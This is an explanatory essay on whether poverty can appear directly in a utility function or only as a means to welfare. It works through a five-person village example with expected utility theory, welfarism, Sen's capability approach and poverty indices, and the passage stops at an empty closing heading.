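# Whether a utility function can contain poverty and other social concepts directly, or only as means to welfare

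## What does it mean to put poverty in a utility function?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that a decision-maker prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choice, and some AI researchers use them to describe what an artificial system should aim at. Anyone writing one for a government, a charity or a machine has to decide how to account for social concepts such as poverty, inequality and discrimination, which describe people's circumstances or relations at a high level. Poverty could be a term of its own, so that an outcome scores lower the more poverty it contains. Alternatively, the function could include only how well each person's life goes. Poverty would then affect the score only through its tendency to make people's lives worse.

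People who argue about this choice are often trying to answer different questions. Some want to know what a function can mathematically contain, others what is worth caring about, and others how to build a machine.

### A village of five

A village of five people is enough to illustrate most of the arguments. Their incomes are 40, 60, 90, 150 and 300. The poverty line, the income below which a person counts as poor, is 100. Three of the five are poor, so the headcount ratio, the share of the population below the line, is 60%. The village's total shortfall, the amount needed to raise all three to the line, is 60 + 40 + 10 = 110.

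Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. A villager who recovers from malaria gains welfare even if her income stays the same. Unless stated otherwise, though, we assume that each villager's welfare is the natural logarithm of her income.

| Income | Shortfall from 100 | Welfare (ln income) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 3.69 |
| 60 | 40 | 4.09 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 |
| 150 | 0 | 5.01 |
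| 300 | 0 | 5.70 |
| Total: 640 | 110 | 23.0 |

The logarithm is crude, but it realistically implies that extra money does less for people who already have a lot. Ten more units of income raise the poorest villager's welfare by about 0.22 and the richest villager's by about 0.03. Because the logarithm makes welfare depend only on income, no villager can have poverty without low welfare, or low welfare without poverty. Some arguments about poverty rely on cases where a person has one without the other, and those arguments need a different function.

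### A score for outcomes

Suppose a planner compares three possible futures for a village: nobody poor, one person poor, and three people poor. She prefers them in that order. If her preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A), numbers can represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for any finite set of options, such preferences have a function u such that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the decision-maker considers B at least as preferable as A. The planner's three futures could be scored 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0. Theorists call such a function ordinal because only the order of its values carries information.

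We need gambles to learn how much the planner prefers one future to another. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed offering a lottery between the best and the worst option and asking what odds would make it exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose she is indifferent between one poor villager for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of nobody poor and a 1/4 chance of three poor. If the worst future scores 0 and the best scores 1, the middle one scores the lottery's expected utility, 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The resulting function is cardinal, so the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. The planner can still pick any zero and any unit, as with temperature scales.

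This procedure gives the same numbers whatever her reasons for these preferences. She may hate poverty itself, the hunger that comes with it, or the sight of shacks from her window.

A person who puts poverty in her utility function is not pursuing the numbers that the function assigns. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry on a website about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), gives the example of an agent that assigns chocolate ice cream a utility of 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. The agent wants the chocolate itself, not some further thing called utility, and doubling every score would not change any of its choices. The theory does not specify which flavour should score higher or whether poverty should count against an outcome. It also differs from utilitarianism, the moral view that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of individuals' well-being.

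### Two meanings of "utility"

The similar names have a common origin. In plain English, "utility" means usefulness. In *‘Utility’*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) traces how the word's meaning changed. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to usefulness in producing benefit, pleasure or happiness. The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition, but after him economists began to use the word for the good an object produces rather than its tendency to produce good. A person's utility came to mean her own good. Economists later also used "utility" to mean the score that represents preferences, without giving up the older meaning.

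Both senses of "utility" are still in use. Broome observes in *Lessons from economics* that when economists judge policies, they write the value of a state of society as W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where uᵢ stands for the well-being of person i. When they study consumers or games, they define utility as whatever a person's preferences maximise, which need not be her own good. Many economists connect the two senses by assuming that one thing is better for a person than another exactly when she prefers it. That assumption can fail for a villager who sends half her income to a sick brother, since she may well prefer the outcome in which she is worse off.

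Broome thinks that gambles make the damage much worse. Suppose a villager is indifferent between an income of 60 for certain and an even chance of 40 or 90. Her choice fits a logarithmic utility function, since ln 60 is halfway between ln 40 and ln 90. To infer that her well-being at 60 is also halfway between her well-being at 40 and at 90, we must assume what Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that risk to a person's well-being is neither good nor bad for her. If such risk is bad for her, and she chooses accordingly, her well-being at 60 is below the midpoint, and she accepts 60 in place of the gamble because it is certain.

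Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale is convenient but has no special ethical standing. One could replace the scale by its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new scale. Giving the original scale ethical weight would make the distribution of income depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling". John Harsanyi later disagreed, and took the scale to measure the subjective importance that people attach to their needs. Broome thinks Harsanyi mistook economists' jargon for ordinary English, but grants that Harsanyi's own work supplied a much better argument for the same conclusion.

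Whether a utility function can contain poverty directly depends on what "utility" means. If it means well-being, a utility function for the village can contain poverty only as something that affects well-being, so the definition settles the question. If it means a score for the planner's preferences, the function can respond to anything she has preferences about. Anyone who switches meanings halfway through an argument reaches the conclusion that only welfare counts without having argued for it. It is safer to use "utility function" for the score and "welfare" for how well a life goes.

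### Welfarism and value for its own sake

A social welfare function ranks whole states of society, usually by the welfare of the individuals in them. One such function adds up the villagers' logarithms and gives 23.0. Another takes the welfare of the worst-off villager and gives 3.69. Both require comparing welfare across people, which preferences alone do not permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can rank every option and every lottery identically even if the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. The village example assumes, without argument, that such comparisons make sense.

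Welfarism is the view that the value of a state of society depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. A welfarist thinks, for instance, that freedom of expression is good because of what it contributes to people's lives. *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) gives an exact version of the view. A single ordering of lists of welfare levels, with one level per person, must determine how any two states rank, whatever else is true of them.

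We can see how strong this is if we drop the logarithm and compare two versions of the village, with each person exactly as well off in one as in the other. In the first, three villagers have incomes under 100, but free food, housing and medicine make up the difference. In the second, everyone has an income of at least 100 and pays for these things. The headcount ratio is 60% in the first and zero in the second, but a welfarist must call them equally good.

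Welfarists can still favour the poor. Blackorby and colleagues note that a welfarist who simply adds up welfare will favour the disadvantaged when sharing out resources, provided that each person's welfare is a strictly concave function of consumption, such as the logarithm, so that each extra unit of consumption adds less welfare than the last. Welfarists can also give priority to the worse-off. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) draws a distinction parallel to Broome's, between "preference welfarism", in which the function takes people's preferences as its inputs, and "welfare welfarism", in which it takes their welfare or happiness. The question about poverty concerns welfare welfarism.

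Welfarism builds on an older distinction in ethics between final and instrumental value. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as happiness is usually thought to be. Something has instrumental value if it is valuable only because of what it brings about, like a villager's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference with a chain of questions, which also works for poverty. Why is it good that the poorest villager earns more? Because her children will eat. Why is that good? Because they will be healthy and free of pain. Eventually the only answer is that it just is good, and whatever we are asking about at that point has final value. The chain doesn't determine where people ought to stop. William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which the encyclopedia reproduces, includes happiness, health and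 freedom, but also a "just distribution of goods and evils". Someone who accepts that last item could object to the distribution of income in the village without first asking how anyone feels.

Philosophers often write "intrinsic" value when they mean "final" value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give a reason to distinguish the two. A dress may be valuable for its own sake because Princess Diana owned it, so its value rests on its relation to her and not on its internal properties. The distinction matters for poverty because much of what people find objectionable about it may lie in the relation between the poor and everyone else.

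Writers on AI alignment usually call final values "terminal". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses a simple decision model to show where each kind of value belongs. A man's sister has pneumonia, and his utility function gives 1 to "sister lives" and 0 to "sister dies". He believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of his two options, so he gives her the penicillin. Penicillin appears nowhere in his utility function. Its value comes entirely from his beliefs about its consequences, so if he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would lose that value without any change to his utility function.

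The same test works on the planner. Suppose she learned that the three poor villagers lived exactly as well as the others. If she stopped minding their poverty, it had mattered to her only as a means. Yudkowsky's closest example is a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and who may notice on reflection that reducing crime is itself a means to saving lives and making them happier. He treats this as fairly obvious and does not argue for it. A term for crime or poverty would fit his model as well as one for lives.

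### Form, ethics and engineering

Three questions are now on the table.

- **Form:** can a utility function take poverty as an argument, that is, as one of its inputs?
- **Ethics:** should poverty count for anything beyond its bearing on welfare?
- **Engineering:** should the designer of an AI system name poverty in the system's objective?

A utility function can contain poverty directly, but that doesn't settle whether it should. A planner can score each future by minus the total shortfall, which gives the village −110 today and 0 if nobody is poor. She could also give higher scores to futures with more poverty, and that would still be a utility function, though a vile one. A welfarist may also use the shortfall as a rough guide to well-being, because incomes are easier to survey.

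The shortfall is only a rough guide to welfare, however. Ten units of income reduce it from 110 to 100 whether they go to the villager with 40 or the one with 90, but total welfare rises by 0.22 if they go to the first and 0.11 if they go to the second. A planner maximizing welfare would therefore choose the poorer villager over the other, while a planner minimizing the shortfall could give the money to either.

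Whether poverty is bad in itself is a separate question from whether a designer should put it in a system's objective. A designer who believes that poverty is bad in itself might still leave it out, for fear that any formula for it would be a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing she cares about. A thoroughgoing welfarist might include it for want of a better measure of welfare. For advanced AI, the AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* reserves the term for the top-level goals of the system itself and excludes the purpose for which its makers built it. Less poverty could therefore be a terminal value for the machine and an instrumental one for the people who made it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *distinctions when discussing utility functions*, similarly distinguishes "operational" utility functions, which a program actually optimises, and notes that such a function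 might not represent anyone's true values.

The questions are still connected. If no function could take poverty as an argument, a designer who works with utility functions could not include it directly in one. But not every designer has to work with them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues at length against treating human preferences, and the utility or reward functions that represent them, as the foundation of alignment.

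Most of the disagreement is about ethics. Welfarists hold that poverty is bad only for what it does to people's lives, chiefly because a change that benefits nobody seems pointless to them. Their opponents value the absence of poverty, or equality, for its own sake, and hold that poverty can make a society worse beyond the harm it does to its members. Others think the distinction between means and ends is too coarse, because being poor might itself be part of a life going badly.

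## Can the function take poverty as an argument, and would its form show that poverty is valued for itself?

Under expected utility theory, a planner can include poverty in her utility function. The theory ranks options by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and she can score those outcomes by any feature she cares about, including how many people are poor. But her function would not show whether she minds poverty for its own sake. A function with a term for poverty can rank every option the same way as one without it, and people can give poverty the same score for different reasons.

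### Poverty as a feature of outcomes

The best-known form of the theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*. He describes a decision using states of the world, which the decision-maker cannot control; consequences, which she cares about; and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. Suppose the village planner must decide whether to dig an irrigation ditch before she knows whether there will be rain or drought that year.

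| | Rain | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the ditch | nobody poor | one villager poor |
| Do nothing | one villager poor | three villagers poor |

She earlier scored these futures at 1 for nobody poor, 3/4 for one and 0 for three. If she thinks drought has a probability of 0.4, digging has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.9. Doing nothing has 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45. She digs, and her function depends only on the number of poor villagers.

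Savage's consequences can include the poverty of strangers. He calls them states of the person rather than states of the world, but lets them cover how other people fare, what God wants, and "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that utility functions must ignore ethics, and attributes this to the selfish preferences found in so many economic models. An outcome can also include how it came about, so the planner could give a lower score to a village where thieves made three people poor than to one where a bad harvest did.

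The planner does have to define outcomes specifically enough because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's axioms are plausible only if a consequence is equally good in whatever state it occurs. If being poor is worse in a drought, when food is expensive, she has to split "one villager poor" into "one villager poor in a rainy year" and "one villager poor in a drought". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, though politeness is not an intrinsic property of the biscuit. Poverty is similar, since an income of 90 makes someone poor only relative to a poverty line.

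Poverty can enter the function even if a complete outcome is a state of the whole universe and physics has no term for poverty. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* criticises a view of outcomes like this one, which it calls "reductive utility". If a full physical description x settles who has what, it also settles the total shortfall S(x), and the planner can set u(x) = −S(x). Nobody could calculate S(x) from the positions of particles. That is a good reason to define the function on incomes, which the planner can find out, but not to leave poverty out.

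A function that scores one moment at a time has more trouble with lasting poverty. Many AI researchers use reward functions, which score each state and action, and add up the scores over time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that such functions cannot easily express preferences about longer stretches of time, such as the desire to keep a promise. Suppose that one of five villagers is 50 short of the poverty line every year for ten years. In another history, the villagers take turns, and each is 50 short for two years. If the reward is minus the current shortfall, both histories score −500. A planner who thinks the first history much worse can express that in a utility function over whole histories. With a reward function, she would have to include a record of past poverty in the description of each state.

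But she cannot give poverty absolute priority without breaking one of the standard axioms. Suppose she would accept no added risk of poverty for anything else, but likes festivals that add none. The continuity axiom requires some gamble between "nobody poor, with a festival" and "one villager poor, no festival" that she finds exactly as good as "nobody poor, no festival". No such gamble exists, because any chance of poverty makes it worse, and with no chance of poverty it is better. Poverty can therefore have a very large weight in a standard utility function, but not an infinite one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a practical problem for a similar absolute ban, on killing innocent people: very many acts carry some small chance of killing one.

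Apart from limits like this, the theory allows so many utility functions that we learn little from finding a poverty term in one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls utility functions "insufficiently constrained" because one can always write a degenerate function that gives a utility of one to exactly the observed sequence of events. If a function with a poverty term fits the planner's choices, many functions without one will fit them too.

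### A number for "there is poverty"

Savage's planner scores whole consequences, so poverty as such never gets a number of its own. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey's decision-maker assigns a desirability to every proposition she considers possible, and "there is poverty in the village" is a proposition like any other. Its desirability is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if it is true:

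Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose the planner thinks that, if there is poverty, there is a 2/3 chance that one villager is poor and a 1/3 chance that three are. The desirability of "there is poverty" is then 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2, compared with 1 for "nobody is poor". If she raised the first chance to 0.8, the desirability would rise to 0.6, although she would mind each outcome as much as before.

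The post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours Jeffrey's framework over Savage's, partly because Savage requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with consequences. If one of the planner's consequences is "one villager poor in a drought", she must rank even an act that has this result when it rains. In Jeffrey's framework she can leave out anything she considers impossible. A commenter replies that Savage's terms are flexible, since the consequences can be any set. The choice of framework matters little for poverty, because a planner can express her dislike of it in either.

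In either framework, giving poverty a low score doesn't show that a person dislikes it for itself. Someone who cares only about hunger will also find "there is poverty" undesirable if she expects poor people to be hungry. She need not believe that poverty causes hunger, because the probabilities in Jeffrey's formula reflect only how strongly she expects hunger if there is poverty.

### One goal, written with and without poverty

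A charity sends two officers to the village. It tells Ines to minimise the total shortfall from the poverty line. It tells Omar to maximise the sum of the villagers' incomes, but to count any income above 100 as 100. Only Ines's instructions seem to be about poverty.

Write yᵢ for the income of person i, z for the poverty line and n for the number of people. Ines's total is the sum of max(z − yᵢ, 0), since a person's shortfall is z − yᵢ if she is poor and zero otherwise. Omar's is the sum of min(yᵢ, z), the smaller of each person's income and the line. If a villager is poor, her capped income and her shortfall add up to yᵢ + (z − yᵢ) = z. If she is not, they add up to z + 0 = z. Adding over all n villagers gives:

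Σ min(yᵢ, z) = nz − Σ max(z − yᵢ, 0)

In the village, the capped incomes sum to 40 + 60 + 90 + 100 + 100 = 390, which equals the right-hand side, 5 × 100 − 110.

As long as the population and the line stay fixed, Omar's score is minus the shortfall, plus 500. Adding a constant to a utility function does not change how it ranks options, even gambles, so Ines and Omar have the same goal, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them work.

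Their instructions nevertheless suggest different values. Ines appears to be fighting a social condition, while Omar appears to be adding up something that individuals have. If each villager's welfare were equal to her capped income, Omar would be maximising total welfare. That theory of welfare would be strange, because a villager with 150 would gain nothing from another 50, but the formula does not rule it out.

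We can also add a poverty term to a function that seems not to have one. Take total welfare in the village, the sum of the logarithms of income. Each logarithm can be measured up or down from the logarithm of the poverty line:

Σ ln yᵢ = n ln z − Σ ln(z/yᵢ) over the poor + Σ ln(yᵢ/z) over everyone else

With the village's incomes, this is 23.03 − 1.53 + 1.50 = 23.00. The subtracted term is zero when nobody is poor and grows as the poor get poorer. Divided by the number of people, it is the Watts index, a recognised measure of poverty. So a planner who cares only about total welfare could truthfully write down a function that subtracts poverty.

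Ines and Omar do disagree if the population changes. Suppose a sixth villager arrives with an income of 70. The shortfall rises from 110 to 140, which Ines counts as worse, while the capped incomes rise from 390 to 460, which Omar counts as better. Moving the poverty line has a similar effect. With the original five villagers and a line of 120, the shortfall is 170 and the capped incomes come to 430, so both totals rise although no one's income has changed. But an officer could take either view of the newcomer whether she minded poverty for itself or only for its effects on people.

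Including inequality can give a function a distinctive form, but that form would not show that inequality is valued for itself. One simple measure of inequality adds up the income gaps between every pair of villagers, which gives 1,220 for the village. If the villager with 90 gets another 10, her gaps with the two poorer villagers grow and her gaps with the two richer ones shrink by the same amount, so the total stays the same. If all four of her neighbours had been poorer than her, the same 10 would have added 40. We could write the shortfall as a sum of separate scores, one for each person's income, but we cannot do that with this measure because the effect of her raise depends on other people's incomes. A welfarist could still include the gaps in her function if she thought that people suffer when others have more.

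### Why poverty gets a bad score

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a utility function cannot represent why someone values a thing. His example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated and values not having the flu. A utility function can give a number to each. It has no way of recording that she values the vaccination because she values not having the flu. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes to split the value of an outcome into two parts:

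V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the agent, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, which it would have even if it led to nothing else. The xᵢ are other outcomes that o affects. The impact of o on x is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it does not:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

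The symbol ¬ means "not". Strictly, de Font-Reaulx wants the probabilities to describe what would happen if someone intervened to bring o about. Otherwise the value assigned to o could be raised or lowered by things that merely tend to accompany it.

Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Karl, both believe that poverty raises a person's chance of going hungry from 0.1 to 0.6. Both give the absence of hunger a value of 0. Ruth minds hunger more than Karl does, but Karl also objects to poverty apart from its effect on hunger.

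| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Value of hunger | −10 | −6 |
| Impact of poverty on hunger | (0.6 − 0.1) × −10 = −5 | (0.6 − 0.1) × −6 = −3 |
| Intrinsic value of poverty, r | 0 | −2 |
| Total value of poverty | −5 | −5 |
| Total value once nobody goes hungry | 0 | −2 |

When asked only how bad poverty is, Ruth and Karl both say −5. If free meals ended hunger, being poor would no longer affect a person's chance of going hungry. Ruth would then stop objecting to poverty, while Karl would still object, though less than before. De Font-Reaulx makes the same point about vaccination, which would have negligible value to someone already immune to the flu.

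His formula differs here from value iteration, a standard way of calculating the value of a state in reinforcement learning. Value iteration would give poverty a value of 0.6 × −10 = −6 for Ruth, because it includes all the hunger she expects among the poor. De Font-Reaulx subtracts the −1 she would expect without poverty, which leaves the −5 due to poverty.

He is right that we cannot tell from the utility of poverty alone why an agent assigns it. But expected utility theory also includes the agent's probabilities, and with these we can often infer the reason. Poverty's intrinsic value is its total value minus the value of its effects, so for Ruth it is −5 − (−5) = 0, and for Karl −5 − (−3) = −2. To calculate this, we need to know what value each of them assigns to hunger and how likely they think poverty is to cause it.

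*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a similar comparison to test large language models. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, the good ending might have a 70% chance from one starting state and a 20% chance from the other. They then checked how closely a model's utilities for all four states matched a pattern in which only the end states are rewarding and a starting state is worth the reward it can be expected to lead to. They report that this pattern fits better as models improve, and take this as evidence that the models value some outcomes instrumentally. Ruth's utilities would fit the pattern perfectly. Karl's would not, because his dislike of hunger accounts for only 3 of the 5 points that separate poverty from its absence.

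Working backwards is only reliable if we know all the effects that matter to the person. Suppose Karl doesn't mind poverty for itself, but thinks it also makes people ill, and his concern about illness accounts for the other 2 points. If we left illness off the list, we would wrongly conclude that he minds poverty for itself. We could also make the opposite mistake. If poverty makes people ill only by making them hungry, the value of hunger already includes the illness, and listing illness separately would count it twice.

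Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose representing a moral theory by its reasons instead of just its verdicts. Their representation specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how they matter. Karl's list of properties would include both poverty and hunger, while Ruth's would include only hunger. Two theories can also permit and require the same actions for different reasons, which Dietrich and List call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content".

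### Keeping everyone's welfare the same

After hunger is abolished, Karl still counts poverty as a loss of 2 points. He may think that being poor is bad for the poor person even if she is well fed, or that poverty makes a society worse even when it makes nobody's life worse. Welfarists can accept the first view but not the second.

To find out which view Karl holds, we can change the amount of poverty while keeping each person's welfare the same, and see whether his ranking changes. We can use the village where free food, housing and medicine make up for three low incomes, and the equally well-off village where nobody is poor. If Karl thinks the village without poverty is better, he cares about something other than welfare.

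The test matches the definition of welfarism exactly. Suppose someone's utility function u gives two outcomes the same score whenever each person has the same welfare in both. Each list of welfare levels then has a single score, so her utility depends only on welfare and we can write u(x) = g(w₁(x), …, wₙ(x)), where wᵢ(x) is the welfare of person i in outcome x. But if u gives different scores to even one pair of outcomes in which each person has the same welfare, no function g of welfare levels can reproduce her scores. Economists have also used such pairs to argue that anyone who gives weight to something besides welfare will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.

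We have to apply the test to what a person would prefer on reflection, which may differ from the function she has written down. The planner who uses the shortfall as a rough guide to welfare has a function that ranks the village without poverty higher. But if she learned that everyone was equally well off in the two villages, she might well say that the shortfall was a poor guide in this case.

The test also depends on a theory of welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, two distributions that give each villager the same welfare also give her the same income, and so contain the same amount of poverty. Poverty is also the same if welfare is income capped at 100, because a person's shortfall is then 100 minus her welfare. On either theory, minus the shortfall is a function of welfare, so Ines counts as a welfarist whatever her motives. We can learn something about her only from cases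 like free food, in which people with low incomes have good lives.

A change in the ranking also does not prove that poverty is the reason for it, because the two villages differ in other ways. Three people in one village rely on free provision that somebody else could withdraw, and a planner might prefer the other village because she values independence. She might also dislike unequal incomes. We could compare villages that differ in only one of these ways, but this would be difficult if dependence on others is part of what she means by poverty. Even if we established that she objects to poverty itself, we would not know whether she ought to.

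A planner who ranked the two villages equally would care only about welfare, but she could also believe that poverty makes a life worse in itself, as well as through hunger, illness or anything else it causes. If being poor is part of what makes a life go badly, as being in pain is, then to keep a poor villager's welfare the same we would have to compensate her with something else, such as better health or more time with her children.

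## Is poverty a cause of low welfare, a part of it, or a sign of it?

When a villager breaks her leg, the fracture causes pain, the pain is part of what makes her month go badly, and her limp is a sign of the injury. A planner who cares about the villager's welfare would set the bone to stop the pain, and would want to stop the pain even if the bone could not be set. Teaching the villager to hide her limp would not improve her welfare.

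Poverty could be a cause of low welfare, a part of it, a sign of it, or several of these at once. If it is only a cause, reducing it is valuable as a means to higher welfare. If it is only a sign, reducing it might help nobody. If being poor is itself part of having low welfare, reducing poverty improves a person's life directly, and even a welfarist should deny that poverty matters only as a means.

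In *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) offers a rough test of whether something is part of a person's standard of living or only a cause of it. If improving that thing while keeping everything else the same raises the person's standard of living, it is valuable in itself and not just through its effects. For example, if a villager's income rises but she never spends the money and feels no safer or prouder for having it, her life seems no better. But we can't apply the test to poverty until we have decided what poverty is and what makes a life go well.

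### What it is to be poor

So far, a villager has counted as poor if her income is below 100. Early surveys of poverty in Britain used a similar standard. Seebohm Rowntree, who studied York in 1899 and 1936, based his poverty line on the cost of food and other basic requirements. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) reports that, by that standard, poverty among York's working class fell from 31% in 1936 to less than 3% in 1951. The Labour Party had already told voters in 1950 that destitution "has been banished".

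The sociologist Peter Townsend thought this much too optimistic. Using a poverty line 40% above the basic rate of public assistance, plus rent, he found that one in seven Britons were poor in 1960. He argued that necessities change with the society, because new goods appear and people come to expect more of each other. On his account, people are poor if they cannot have what their society generally regards as a reasonable standard of living. His index of deprivation included going without a cooked breakfast most days and not usually having a roast joint on Sundays.

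The simplest relative poverty line is a fraction of the median income. *A Philosophical Review of Poverty* (Wolff, Lamb and Zur-Szpiro, 2015) reports that the political philosopher Brian Barry suggested half, because he thought people are not excluded from society if those in the middle have only twice as much as they do. The village's median income is 90, so Barry's line would be 45 and only the villager with 40 would be poor. If a drought halves every income, the line falls to 22.5 and there is still one poor villager, with an income of 20. Under the fixed line of 100, the number of poor villagers rises from three to four.

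Sen objects that a measure of poverty has to register a disaster like the Dutch famine of 1944–45, even if it leaves everyone's relative position unchanged. Nor is having less than others enough to make someone poor. He gives the example of a man who can buy only one Cadillac a day when his neighbours can buy two. (Townsend's own view was subtler than a fraction of average income, which he treated as a makeshift.)

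But Sen agrees with Townsend that the goods a person needs can depend on what other people have. He cites Adam Smith's observation that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The shoes are necessary only because other people wear them, but the person needs them to avoid being ashamed at all, not just to be no more ashamed than the neighbours. Similarly, a child may need a television to keep up at school in Britain but not in Tanzania, although children in both countries have the same need for an education. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in terms of what people are able to do, but often relative in terms of the goods they need to do it.

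Sen calls what people are able to do or be their capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* distinguishes these from functionings, the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. Someone who is fasting may be as badly nourished as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could eat. A bicycle, which is neither a capability nor a functioning, gives most people the ability to get about, but not someone who can't ride it.

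In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (1999) defines poverty as the deprivation of basic capabilities. He argues that these deprivations matter in themselves, whereas low income is "only instrumentally significant". Other things besides income also affect capabilities, and the effect of income varies from person to person. Suppose the villager with 150 is disabled and has to spend 80 on help and equipment before she can do what her neighbours do unaided. She has 70 left for everything else, less than the villager with 90, but she would not count as poor by income. A survey of family incomes could also miss a girl whose parents spend most of the money on her brothers. Sen warns against defending schools and clinics merely as ways to raise the incomes of the poor, because that treats income, which is a means, as the end.

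Wolff and colleagues accept much of Sen's capability approach as an account of how well people's lives go, but not as a definition of poverty. They object that defining poverty as a lack of capabilities would make it very hard to measure, since Sen does not specify which capabilities count or how much of each a person needs. It would also separate the concept from more than a century of research on people with low incomes. And it would count as poor some people whom few would call poor, such as a rich woman who lacks a capability because the law bars members of her religion from a profession.

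Researchers have made some progress in measurement with the Alkire–Foster method, which builds on Sen's approach and measures several kinds of deprivation together. Most of the work of OPHI, a poverty research centre at Oxford, is based on it. Wolff and colleagues object that such measures cover only a few of the capabilities Sen cares about, partly because data are lacking, and that their thresholds are so low that they would show hardly any poverty in rich countries. They would instead use "poverty" to mean a lack of resources, and treat it as the most important cause of capability deprivation.

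This dispute is partly about what the word "poverty" means. Both sides agree that money is a means and that being unable to eat, learn or appear in public without shame is bad in a more basic way. But they would disagree about whether poverty is bad only as a means. Sen's own argument implies that poverty is bad only as a means if it is defined as low income, but bad in itself if it is defined as capability deprivation.

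### Adding up the poor

Even if everyone agreed that a villager with less than 100 is poor, they could disagree about how much poverty the village contains. The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke devised a family of indices that covers several of the possible answers:

P_α = (1/n) Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α, adding over the poor only

As before, z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the income of person i and n is the number of people in the village. The fraction (z − yᵢ)/z is a poor person's shortfall as a share of the line. It is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three poor villagers. The exponent α determines how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one.

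If α is 0, each poor person counts as 1 and the index is the headcount ratio, 3/5 = 0.6. If α is 1, each counts in proportion to her shortfall, and the index is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1)/5 = 0.22, the poverty gap index. If α is 2, we square the shortfalls before adding them, which gives (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.01)/5 = 0.106, the squared-gap index.

| | Headcount ratio | Gap index | Squared-gap index |
|---|---|---|---|
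| The village today | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.106 |
| The poorest villager's income falls from 40 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.196 |
| The villager with 40 loses 5 to the villager with 60 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.111 |
| The villager with 150 gives 55 to the villager with 40 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.035 |

In 1976 Sen complained that the headcount ratio ignores how poor the poor are. If the poorest villager loses three-quarters of her income, the ratio stays at 0.60. The gap index does rise, but it doesn't change when 5 units pass from the poorest villager to a less poor one. Sen argued that a sensible measure must also depend on how the total shortfall is spread among the poor. He proposed this index:

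P = H[I + (1 − I)G]

H is the headcount ratio, and I is the average shortfall of the poor as a share of the poverty line, 0.367 in the village. G is the Gini coefficient of the incomes of the poor, a measure of inequality. G is 0.175 in the village, so Sen's index, P, is 0.6 × (0.367 + 0.633 × 0.175) = 0.287. If the three poor villagers shared their income equally, G would be 0 and P would equal the gap index, 0.22.

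The last row of the table is harder to judge. The villager with 150 gives 55 to the villager with 40, which leaves both at 95, just below the line. Sen once gave some support to the principle that measured poverty should fall whenever a poor person receives money from someone richer, but he later pointed out that it suits a measure of inequality better than a measure of poverty. If 100 is the income at which a person can take part in community life, the gift excludes the giver, and the recipient remains excluded. If nothing special happens at 100, it is hard to see why the increase in the headcount should matter.

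A planner therefore has to make ethical judgements to choose an index, since she can't work out which exponent to use from the incomes alone. None of these numbers, such as a headcount ratio of 0.6, is part of a villager's life in the way that hunger or shame can be. A planner who tried to improve such a number for its own sake could make people's lives worse.

### Where the line goes

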